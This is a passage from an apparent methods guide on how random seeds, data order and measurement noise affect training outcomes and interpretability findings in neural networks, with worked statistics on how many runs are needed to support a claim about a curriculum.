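Depth also changed the shape of the distribution. With a center-embedded share of 90%, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller networks lack the capacity to apply either rule consistently. If exactly 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, both depths would have averaged about 70%, even though no six-layer run would have scored near 70%.

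The two peaks also appeared when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the loss, which changes smoothly with the probability of the correct answer. They checked this because scoring answers as right or wrong could itself create two peaks. A network that gives the correct auxiliary a probability of 51% gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%, so small differences in probability could become large differences in score. They also applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest single-peaked distribution, and it rejected a single peak.

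Some evidence of the same pattern exists in larger models. Zhao and colleagues made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. They then continued training each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of runs scored near 0% on the MMLU exam questions because they didn't answer in the required format, while the other group scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When questions made up over 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above that level. This is weaker evidence about rules than the grammar experiments, because the split is mainly in answer format and the runs shared most of their pretrained weights.

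### Smooth and sudden curves from the same recipe

Researchers often train one network at each of several sizes and plot how an ability grows with size. Some abilities appear suddenly at a certain size, and researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Zhao and colleagues show that the seed can determine whether a jump appears. They trained networks with 250 seeds at each size to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. With the same data and settings, one seed gave an abrupt jump and another a nearly straight line.

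The following invented numbers illustrate how this can happen.

| Invented example | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Score of a successful run | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Score of a failed run | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average score | 6 | 15 | 33 | 58 | 86 |

Both the share of successful runs and the score of a successful run rise steadily with network size. But a researcher who trains one network per size gets only five draws. These are effectively independent even if the seed number stays the same, because the same number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes. About 68% of the resulting curves stay at 5, jump once at a size determined by luck, and remain high. About 31% go up and down, and about one in 225 rises smoothly from 30 to 90. Someone who plotted a curriculum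 and a random order with one run per size could easily conclude that the curriculum made the ability appear earlier.

Averages over many runs can mislead too. If a share p of runs succeed, the average score is

p × (average of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (average of failed runs),

so it can change because p changes or because the runs within a group do. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as Zhao and colleagues widened the network. The average among successful runs, meaning those above 50%, improved throughout. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

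### Runs that commit and runs that oscillate

Not every run settles on a rule. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of five mixtures of center-embedded and right-branching statements, changing the initialization and data order together. They tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured its instability by total variation, the average change in accuracy between consecutive tests:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|.

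Acc_t is the out-of-distribution accuracy at test t, and |T| is the number of tests, which is 150 for a run of 300,000 steps. A run that climbs from 0% to 100% without ever falling has a total variation of 100/150 ≈ 0.7 points, however fast it climbs. A run whose accuracy moves by 30 points between each test and the next has a total variation of 30 points.

In every mixture, all the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, which Qin and colleagues call committing to a rule. Less stable runs applied either rule less consistently at the end. Qin and colleagues found two clear peaks only after excluding the unstable runs, whereas Zhao and colleagues found them without excluding any runs. This may be because Zhao and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, giving more runs time to settle.

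In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) offer a plausible explanation for the oscillation. They removed selected attention heads from a trained network to isolate one subnetwork that follows the grammatical rule and another that follows the word-position rule. Both were present throughout training, even when the full network mostly followed one rule. If the two are close to balanced, a small change in the weights could switch the network's answers. Two runs that follow the same rule may also have different internal circuits, so counting runs per rule only partly describes the mechanisms they learned.

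The composition of the data affects which rule runs learn and how many of them commit to one. Runs trained mostly on center-embedded statements usually commit to the grammatical rule, and those trained mostly on right-branching ones to the word-position rule. More even mixtures produce more unstable runs. Replacing just 1% of a purely center-embedded set with right-branching statements made runs much less likely to learn the grammatical rule. At the other extreme, runs with 1% center-embedded statements consistently scored 0%, but when Qin and colleagues removed that 1%, the runs learned neither rule and scored about 25%, the level of guessing. A curriculum that accidentally drops or repeats 1% of the examples could therefore change the outcome through composition alone.

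The variety of sentence structures has a separate effect on whether runs commit to a rule. Qin and colleagues kept the number of center-embedded statements fixed and changed how many different structures they contained. With at least 50 structures, runs reliably committed to the grammatical rule. They oscillated with 5 to 20 structures, and with fewer than five they were stable but had not committed to a rule. Runs trained with only one structure applied the grammatical rule to that structure and similar ones, but guessed on very different ones. A stable score is therefore not enough to show that a run has learned a general rule.

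### Three rules for brackets

A second task with competing rules comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which also supplied the earlier comparison between initialization and data order. In the paper, 270 small Transformers were trained to accept or reject sequences of brackets. A network can follow the equal-count rule, which requires as many opening as closing brackets, or the nesting rule, which also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. In training, every sequence satisfies both rules or neither. The out-of-distribution test contains sequences such as "())(", which have equal counts but don't nest. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 100%, while one that follows the equal-count rule accepts them all and scores 0%.

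Eighteen networks followed a third rule, accepting any test sequence that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the others. About 55% of the test sequences begin with a closing bracket, so these networks scored about 55%. They gave nearly identical answers to individual sequences, so the score does not reflect switching inconsistently between the two main rules. They must use something else on familiar sequences, where the first-symbol rule would often fail but all 270 networks were at least 99% accurate.

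The 270 runs comprise 15 for each of 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. Width made no detectable difference, but depth and weight decay did.

| Depth | Runs | Outcomes on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, no weight decay | 30 | 18 follow the first-symbol rule, the rest equal-count |
| 1 layer, with weight decay | 60 | All follow equal-count |
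| 2 layers | 90 | Mostly lean towards nesting; 15 score at least 90%, about 2% score below 20% |
| 3 layers | 90 | Widely spread; 13 score at least 90%, 20 score below 10% |

Weight decay favoured the equal-count rule in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule in networks with two. The results therefore do not support the idea that one rule is easier for every network.

The paper describes rule-following as a matter of distinct categories rather than degree. That fits the one-layer networks well but the three-layer ones less well. By the paper's criterion, a run has settled if its accuracy stays at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for more than 99% of the remaining training. Only 53% of the runs settled, and even after adding the eighteen first-symbol networks to these, about 40% had no clear rule.

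The setting determines how much one unusual run can show. All 60 one-layer runs with weight decay followed the equal-count rule, so a single curriculum run that did something else would be noteworthy. A three-layer run could end up almost anywhere between the two rules. In the most extreme case, mentioned earlier, shuffling alone produced a range of more than 90 points, which is enough to take a network from one rule almost to the other.

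Runs may also be especially likely to disagree when a rule is barely learnable. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on black-and-white patterns divided into groups of pixels, where each group must contain an even number of pixels of one colour. The generators learned the rule reliably for groups of up to four pixels, unreliably for groups of six, and never within a million steps for groups of nine or more. If chance helps decide which runs succeed near such a limit, the seed may matter a great deal when a researcher picks a task because random-order training only just fails on it, hoping that a curriculum will help.

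### Counting runs instead of averaging scores

Suppose that 60% of random-order runs learn the grammatical rule and score 100%, and the rest score 0%. The mean is 60%, a score that no run has. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49, or 49 points, so one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 11% to 109%, which is above the maximum possible score.

The standard deviation also adds no information here. If a share p of runs score 100% and the others 0%, it is always √(p(1 − p)), which is the same for shares of 40% and 60%. A curriculum that raised the share from 60% to 95% would cut the standard deviation to 22 points, and so would one that lowered the share to 5%. A paper might report that either curriculum "stabilized" training, although nearly all runs would learn the grammatical rule under the first and almost none would under the second.

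Now suppose that a researcher trains three networks with a curriculum and all three learn the grammatical rule. This looks like a reliable effect, but if the curriculum does nothing, the probability of it is

0.6³ = 0.216,

or about 22%. Six successes out of six would have a probability of 4.7%. Even this assumes that the 60% is exact, whereas in practice it is an estimate from a limited number of random-order runs. The comparison is then between two estimated shares, for which Fisher's exact test is a standard choice.

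In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) train networks to say whether the sum of five integers is even or odd. A shortcut is to check whether the largest number is even or odd. Chou and Hoang varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and tested the networks on sequences where it gives the wrong one. They count a run as successful if the network gets all 2,048 test sequences right at some point in training.

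| Training examples on which the shortcut works | Successful runs, one layer with one attention head | Successful runs, two layers with two heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

More examples that favour the shortcut made the larger networks more likely to learn the true rule and the smaller ones less likely. This is an effect of data composition, not order, but a claim about a curriculum could take the same form. With 30 runs per condition, the difference between 0 and 23 runs is far too large for seed variation to explain. The difference between 13 and 23 is less clear, and with three runs per condition it would often disappear or reverse.

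For tasks like question formation, it is better to count three groups of runs than two, because some runs follow neither rule. Suppose that of 100 random-order runs, 30 learn the grammatical rule, 20 learn the word-position rule and 50 follow neither. With a curriculum, the numbers are 60, 40 and 0. The curriculum doubled the share of runs that learned each rule, so it made runs more likely to follow a rule without favouring either one. If a researcher reported only the share of grammatical runs, readers would probably conclude that the curriculum favoured the grammatical rule.

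Researchers also need to fix the boundaries between groups in advance, because someone who tried several could make a small difference look larger. Qin and colleagues count a run as committed if it scores above 95% or below 5%. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, count the runs that ever pass 80%, so the shares from the two papers are not directly comparable.

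### Where training stops

An oscillating run's final score depends on when training stops. Accuracy on familiar examples can't guide the choice of stopping point, because it stays at 100% while the out-of-distribution score swings. Qin and colleagues found that, with the original question-formation data, all runs scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test at about the time their training loss levelled off. Accuracy on that test began to rise only later, often with large swings, and some runs were still unstable at the end even though the learning rate had been falling.

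This may be why Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, reached the opposite conclusion, that Transformers favour the word-position rule. Murty and colleagues attribute such findings largely to stopping training once accuracy on familiar examples stops improving. In their own experiments, with ten seeds, average accuracy on question formation was below 40% at that point but approached 90% by the end of training. Ahuja and colleagues point to the training objective. The earlier networks were trained only to produce the output, whereas those of Murty and colleagues were trained to predict every word, including the input. Ahuja and colleagues found that only the second objective consistently led to the grammatical rule. Both explanations could be right, but Murty and colleagues' runs show that the stopping point matters even when the objective stays the same.

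Longer training doesn't always favour the better rule. When Chou and Hoang increased weight decay, 21 of 30 larger networks still reached a perfect score in the condition where the shortcut works 90% of the time, but 15 of the 21 later fell back to nearly following the shortcut. The success rate is 70% counting every run that reached the true rule at any point, and 20% counting only those that kept it.

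A curriculum could change when runs switch rules without changing which rule they finally learn. If it made runs switch 50,000 steps earlier, a comparison in the middle of training might show many more runs following the grammatical rule with the curriculum, while a comparison at the end might show no difference. To tell an effect on timing from an effect on the final rule, researchers need to test both groups throughout training and choose the final step before seeing the results.

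Researchers can classify each run by its behaviour over a stretch of late training instead of by one test. Choosing each run's best checkpoint is worse than using the last one, because it inflates the scores of unstable runs. A run that swings between 10% and 95% would be scored at 95%, so a curriculum that only made training less stable would appear to increase the number of networks that learn grammar.

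## Seed spread in circuits and the noise of measuring them

Testing a claim about a learned mechanism sometimes requires inspecting the inside of the network, and the inspection adds a second source of variation. Two networks can seem different because training made them different, or because the inspection tool gives a different result each time. Biderman and colleagues point out that most research on internal mechanisms uses one network, often at one point in training, and variation between seeds can't be measured from a single network.

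### Circuits and interchange interventions

A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. A circuit is a small set of these components and the connections between them that can reproduce most of the network's performance on a particular task.

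An interchange intervention tests whether a set of components carries a particular piece of information. For example, a good model completes the prompt *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* with *Mary*. In a second prompt, called the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is *John*. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the outputs of a few attention heads with their outputs on the donor prompt. If the model now prefers *John*, those heads were enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

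*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each set of components by how often this works. It defines circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set that scores above a chosen threshold, such as 0.95.

### Circuit size across seeds

He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a binary sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four. A third of these runs needed only two units, so a curriculum network that needed two instead of the usual three would be unremarkable.

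They also compared five language models that a Stanford project had trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, using the same recipe but a different seed for each. All five choose the right name in at least 98.9% of prompts like the one about Mary and John. Each model has only 144 attention heads, so He and colleagues could test every head and every pair. They searched for larger sets among the 14 most influential heads.

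| Seed | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.90 | Size at 0.95 | Size at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The seeds differ in circuit size at a threshold of 0.95 but agree at 0.90 and 0.98, even though the underlying scores are the same in all three columns. Two models whose best pairs of heads score 0.951 and 0.949 would be nearly identical, yet at 0.95 the first would have a two-head circuit and the second a circuit of at least three heads.

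The same thing can happen within one run. In the second half of training, the best pair of heads in the seed 21 model scored 0.958, 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and 0.963 at successive checkpoints. Its circuit size at the 0.95 threshold therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. If a curriculum run and an ordinary run had stopped at different points, this fluctuation alone could have produced a difference in circuit size.

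The best-pair scores have a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the five seeds. The best pair in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which was trained with a different recipe, scores only 0.466, about 14 of these standard deviations below the five-seed average. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the seed.

In all five models, the best pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. The heads' numbers within a layer differ, but those numbers are arbitrary, because a researcher could renumber the heads in a layer, and rearrange the weights to match, without changing what the network computes. If the networks started from different initializations, a claim that a curriculum moved a function from head 4 to head 7 of the same layer would therefore be meaningless. A third head may only mean that the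 same information is spread more widely, not that the network uses a different algorithm.

### Similar heads in different layers

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how language models use context to interpret ambiguous words. *Lamb* means one thing in *marinated lamb* and another in *friendly lamb*, so they looked for the attention head that attends most strongly from the noun to the word before it. They searched nine runs of the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers. The head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Its attention to the preceding word rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, regardless of layer.

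The timing was therefore much more reproducible than the location. If the split is even, the head will form in different layers in half of all pairs of runs. A researcher who compared one curriculum run with one shuffled run would then have a 50% chance of finding the head in a different layer and attributing the change to the curriculum, even if data order had no effect.

As with the recurrent networks and the GPT-2 models, each of these runs trained the whole network separately. Rivière and Trott say the runs used the same sequence of tokens, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained them, changed the data order along with the initialization. Either change could explain the difference in layer.

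Two details weaken the idea that these heads all do the same job. Picking the most attentive head has the same problem as a threshold, because if heads in both layers attend strongly, a small change can decide which ranks first. And Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the main releases of the models, not in the nine extra runs. In the main release of the smallest model, disabling two heads in layer 3 did impair disambiguation. But when the phrase was *friendly sort of lamb*, the stronger of the two attended mostly to *of*, so it may just attend to the previous word, whatever that is.

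### Retraining only the measuring tool

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe another network's internal activity. It has thousands of features, ideally each with a recognizable meaning, and expresses the activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether retraining the autoencoder gives the same features. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights.

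Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% were shared. With a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some older autoencoder designs were more consistent, and so were autoencoders with fewer features or more training.

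The language model stayed the same throughout this experiment, so all the variation is measurement noise, which comes from measuring the same trained network again. If researchers trained one autoencoder on a curriculum network and another on a shuffled network, and 42% of the features matched, the match rate would be the same as the one this experiment found between two autoencoders trained on a single network.

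The unmatched features are not necessarily errors. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features have little individual effect on the model's predictions but together reflect structure that reappears across seeds. For example, suppose some of the activity varies in three dimensions. One autoencoder describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The best pairing gives each pair a cosine similarity of 0.67, so by the 0.7 criterion the two autoencoders share no features, although both describe the same space. Comparing the spaces instead of the individual directions would show that they match.

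### One network, many circuits

Automated methods for finding circuits are also noisy. They usually estimate how much each connection, or edge, affects the answer on a sample of prompts, then keep the most important ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the resulting circuit as an estimate that depends on this sample. They applied one family of methods to three fixed language models and measured the overlap between two circuits A and B by

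J = (edges in both A and B) / (edges in A or B or both).

For each task, the circuit search was repeated on each of 100 new samples drawn with replacement from the original prompts. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of the same size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. Overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and with paraphrases (0.799).

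Part of this noise comes from real differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exactly calculated effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With a popular approximation, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces the error, but edges near the cutoff can still enter or leave the circuit.

The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. On one task, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%. They shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8.

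In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the settings much more widely for GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about Mary and John. He combined different search methods, ways of disabling edges, evaluation metrics, cutoffs, prompt formats and prompt samples. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He converted each circuit into a short description of where in the network the behaviour arises and how spread out it is. The descriptions differed for 73% of pairs of combinations, and the median overlap between circuits was 4%.

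Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely within a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of only 0.1%. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, which limits their overlap to 4% whatever edges they contain. When he compared only circuits of equal size, the descriptions still differed in 27% of pairs, which is a lot for a single network.

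Using the same prompt sample throughout reduced the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, while using the same evaluation metric reduced it by 14 points. This doesn't contradict the results of Méloux and colleagues, because Mahale's descriptions are too coarse to reflect most changes in individual edges. But a researcher who repeats a measurement only with new prompts may miss most of the uncertainty.

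### Separating measurement noise from seed spread

To separate the two, a researcher can measure each network several times. Write Y_ik for the k-th measurement of network i. Then

Y_ik = μ + u_i + e_ik,

where μ is the overall average, u_i is how far network i really differs from it, and e_ik is the measurement error. If the errors are independent, the variance of a single measurement of a randomly chosen network is

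σ²_total = σ²_between + σ²_within.

The within-run part, σ²_within, is the variance across repeated measurements of one network. Averaging m measurements per network divides this part by m, so

σ²_between ≈ (variance of the network averages) − σ²_within / m.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher finds the circuit in each of four networks three times, using new prompts each time, and counts the edges in each circuit found.

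| Network | First | Second | Third | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 45 | 45 | 43 | 12 |
| 2 | 56 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 12 |
| 3 | 49 | 43 | 49 | 47 | 12 |
| 4 | 44 | 44 | 50 | 46 | 12 |

The within-run variance is 12 and the variance of the four averages is 14. The between-run variance is therefore about 14 − 12/3 = 10, and the total variance is 22. Measurement noise accounts for more than half of the variation in single measurements. More measurements per network would reduce this noise in the averages, but their standard deviation would not fall below √10 ≈ 3.2 edges, because the networks themselves differ. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the data contain no sign of a difference between networks.

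The same calculation shows that the five GPT-2 models really differ. Sampling error would account for only about 2% of the variance between their best-pair scores, which come from 2,048 prompt pairs. With 100 pairs per model, it would account for about a third.

Circuit sizes need even more care, because searching many sets for one that passes a threshold tends to pick sets that score well by chance. He and colleagues tested this by setting the threshold half a percentage point above the true score of the best set. At least one set still appeared to pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

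Measuring the noise in a circuit search requires repeating it with at least a new sample of prompts, while for a sparse autoencoder it requires retraining the autoencoder. Settings such as the evaluation metric are chosen rather than randomly drawn, so averaging over them makes less sense. It is better to fix them before comparing the two groups of networks, then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable settings.

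Another option is to make the tool less sensitive. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search many times, each time deleting every example with probability p. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and leave it undecided if neither inclusion nor exclusion is consistent enough. They prove that, with high confidence, no combination of up to r additions, deletions or replacements of examples can change the decisions they do make, where r is

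log(1.5 − τ) / log p,

rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. This controls the noise from the choice of examples, but not the effect of the settings or the variation between trained networks.

### Different circuits, one computation

Circuits that reliably differ in structure may still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five fixed Pythia models, using a task in which the model had to copy a token that had followed the same five tokens earlier in the text. For each model, they ran the search three times on text from each of four word-frequency ranges and three times on a mixture. The circuits differed, and those for rare words were larger, so the models seemed to have specialized mechanisms for rare words.

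They then tested each circuit on every kind of text. Edges found only with one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most ranges were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that internal representations could be swapped across ranges. Repeating the search within one range gave different circuits as well. This is probably because the search removes edges one at a time, and where two routes carry the same information, it can remove either. A tiny difference in the prompts may then decide which stays.

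Such a result would mean little if the tests could never find a difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small Transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorized answer when given another. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the tests detected the difference. For the copying task itself, the tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and they didn't look for specialization within individual components.

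Mahale disputes that this explains his own results. His circuits agreed only slightly more than chance on which prompts they got right (Cohen's κ was 0.015, where 0 is chance). However, a third of them had just ten edges, and his smallest circuits were right about half the time. Guessing between two names would do as well, and circuits that guess can't be expected to agree. Guessing doesn't explain why κ was also low for large circuits that were right about 95% of the time. But those circuits could still share a computation on the prompts they get right, even if they fail on different ones.

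The 75 circuits show that differences between circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms, even without seed-to-seed variation. But they come from only five networks, fifteen from each, and Bayat Makou and colleagues retrained none of the networks, so they don't show that two separately trained networks with different circuits compute the same thing.

### What a claim about data order has to show

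Suppose a researcher finds a two-head circuit in a network trained on easy examples first and a three-head circuit in one trained on shuffled examples. Measuring both networks repeatedly would show whether the difference is real or comes from the choice of prompts and threshold. If it is real, the researcher would next compare these networks with other shuffled ones, using the same tool and settings. The comparison also needs a measure that has the same meaning across separately trained networks, such as a score or a layer rather than a head's number.

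The difference must also matter for how the network works. If the curriculum changed the mechanism, some intervention should affect the curriculum networks differently from the shuffled ones, in the way the proposed mechanism predicts. Yang and Park provide evidence of this kind: they transferred internal representations from a good run to poor ones, which improved the poor runs' generalization.

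Examining a network's internals is most useful when the rival mechanisms give the same answers on every available test. If their answers differ on some available test, as with the nesting and equal-count rules for brackets, scoring the answers is simpler and involves far less measurement noise than finding a circuit.

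## How many runs are needed and which test to use

Networks trained with different seeds differ even when each is measured accurately, so a researcher has to train several. How many depends mainly on the size of the claimed effect relative to the seed spread, σ. Suppose an experiment has two arms, one trained on the curriculum and the other on random orders. Detecting an effect of 2σ takes about six runs per arm, and detecting an effect of 1σ takes about 17.

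In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) simulated comparisons between methods, using the variation they had measured on five tasks. Comparisons based on one run of each method missed about 75% of the improvements worth detecting, and showed an improvement about 10% of the time when there was none.

### The procedure

Most decisions, like the choice of measure, have to come before the first curriculum run.

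1. Choose one main measure on which the rival mechanisms give different answers. Write down which way the curriculum should move it and the smallest change that would matter. Fix the length of training, the treatment of failed runs and the statistical test at the same time.
2. Train the random-order baseline with a new shuffle for every run and, for a claim about what usually happens, a new initialization too.
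3. Use the spread of the baseline to calculate how many curriculum runs the smallest interesting change requires.
4. Train the curriculum from several initializations. Wherever its rule leaves the order open, as it does among equally easy examples, reshuffle for every run.
5. Train some runs on control orders, such as the curriculum reversed.
6. Apply the chosen test and report every run, including the failures.

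Unless the ties are reshuffled, every curriculum run uses the same sequence of examples, and the result may be specific to that sequence.

The control orders help identify the cause of an effect. If easy-first and hard-first orders both double the share of runs that learn the grammatical rule, starting with easy examples can't be the reason. The reason might be that both orders put similar examples next to each other. Sorting the examples by something irrelevant, such as the first letter of each sentence, would test that explanation.

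Kirouane and Petrocheilos treat reruns with new seeds as the control condition of the experiment, rather than as an extra to add if there is computing time left. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a preregistered design that includes such reruns, comparing two architectures for agents in simulated grid worlds with the same 30 training seeds for both.

### Runs per arm

Let Δ be the true difference between the two arms' means, and n the number of runs in each arm. The difference between the two observed averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, a two-sided test calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. For 80% of experiments to pass that threshold, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. This gives Δ = 2.8 σ√(2/n), or

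n ≈ 16σ²/Δ².

If Δ = σ, the formula gives 16 runs per arm, and if Δ = 2σ, it gives four. The formula assumes that σ is known, but in practice σ must be estimated from the same few runs. The t-test allows for this by raising the threshold, which increases the numbers to 17 and six. The correction matters most for small experiments. With four runs per arm, the t-test has only about a 65% chance of detecting a difference of 2σ.

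Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs. On the subject–object swaps in HANS, the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues had a standard deviation of 17 points. With that much variation, detecting an improvement of 34 points would take six runs per arm, and detecting one of 10 points would take about 46.

The baseline and curriculum groups can differ in size. With 100 baseline runs, nine curriculum runs are enough to detect a difference of σ. Even with unlimited baseline runs, the comparison would need at least eight curriculum runs, because their average has its own uncertainty.

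The estimate of σ from n runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 50% for three runs and 24% for ten. If the true σ is 24% higher than the estimate, the experiment needs 54% more runs than planned.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show that a small pilot can lead researchers to plan far too few runs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. One of their examples needed 17 runs per algorithm. A researcher whose five-run pilot underestimated the standard deviation by 40%, which is not unusual with five runs, would have planned seven. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten pilot runs. For a claim about data order, the pilot runs can also serve as the random-order baseline,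 which makes the larger pilot less wasteful.

Few runs also make it hard to show that a curriculum has no effect. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a paper on modelling droplets, trains every model with three seeds and counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. The paper acknowledges that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a smaller one. With three runs per arm, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 2.3 pooled standard deviations on either side of the observed value. Even if the two averages are identical, the curriculum could still have an effect of two standard deviations.

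### One curriculum run against a baseline

Sometimes there is only one curriculum run, perhaps because it was expensive or because someone else trained it. The relevant comparison is then with the range in which one more random-order run would probably fall. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where the mean and standard deviation s come from n baseline runs, and t is the two-sided 5% value of the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root represents the variation of the new run, and the 1/n represents the uncertainty of the baseline mean.

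| Baseline runs | Uncertainty of the standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | mean ± 5.0 s |
| 5 | 35% | mean ± 3.0 s |
| 10 | 24% | mean ± 2.4 s |
| 20 | 16% | mean ± 2.1 s |
| 100 | 7% | mean ± 2.0 s |

With three baseline runs, the new run has to be five standard deviations from the mean to count as unusual. The usual rule of two standard deviations is about right only with 20 or more runs.

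For the swaps in HANS, the interval runs from −15% to 53%. Scores can't be negative, so the normal distribution fits them poorly. A test based on ranks doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the curriculum has no effect, its run is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 runs, so it beats all n baseline runs with probability 1/(n + 1). At least 39 baseline runs are therefore needed to reach the two-sided 5% level.

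A run outside the interval is evidence that the curriculum has an effect, but it gives very little information about how often that effect would recur.

### Permutation tests and Fisher's exact test

A permutation test also does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. If the curriculum had no effect, every way of dividing the scores between the "curriculum" and "random" groups would have been equally likely. The p-value is the share of all these divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

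Suppose, with invented numbers, that four random-order runs score 3, 8, 12 and 21, and four curriculum runs score 15, 22, 31 and 40. The averages are 11 and 27, a difference of 16 points. There are 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two groups of four, and four of them have averages that differ by at least 16 points in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4/70 ≈ 0.057.

The number of ways to divide the runs into two groups limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs per group, there are only 20 ways. Even if every curriculum run beats every random-order run, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, because the division with the two groups swapped is equally extreme. No result can therefore be significant at the 5% level by this test. The smallest possible p-value is 2/70 ≈ 0.029 with four runs per group and 2/252 ≈ 0.008 with five.

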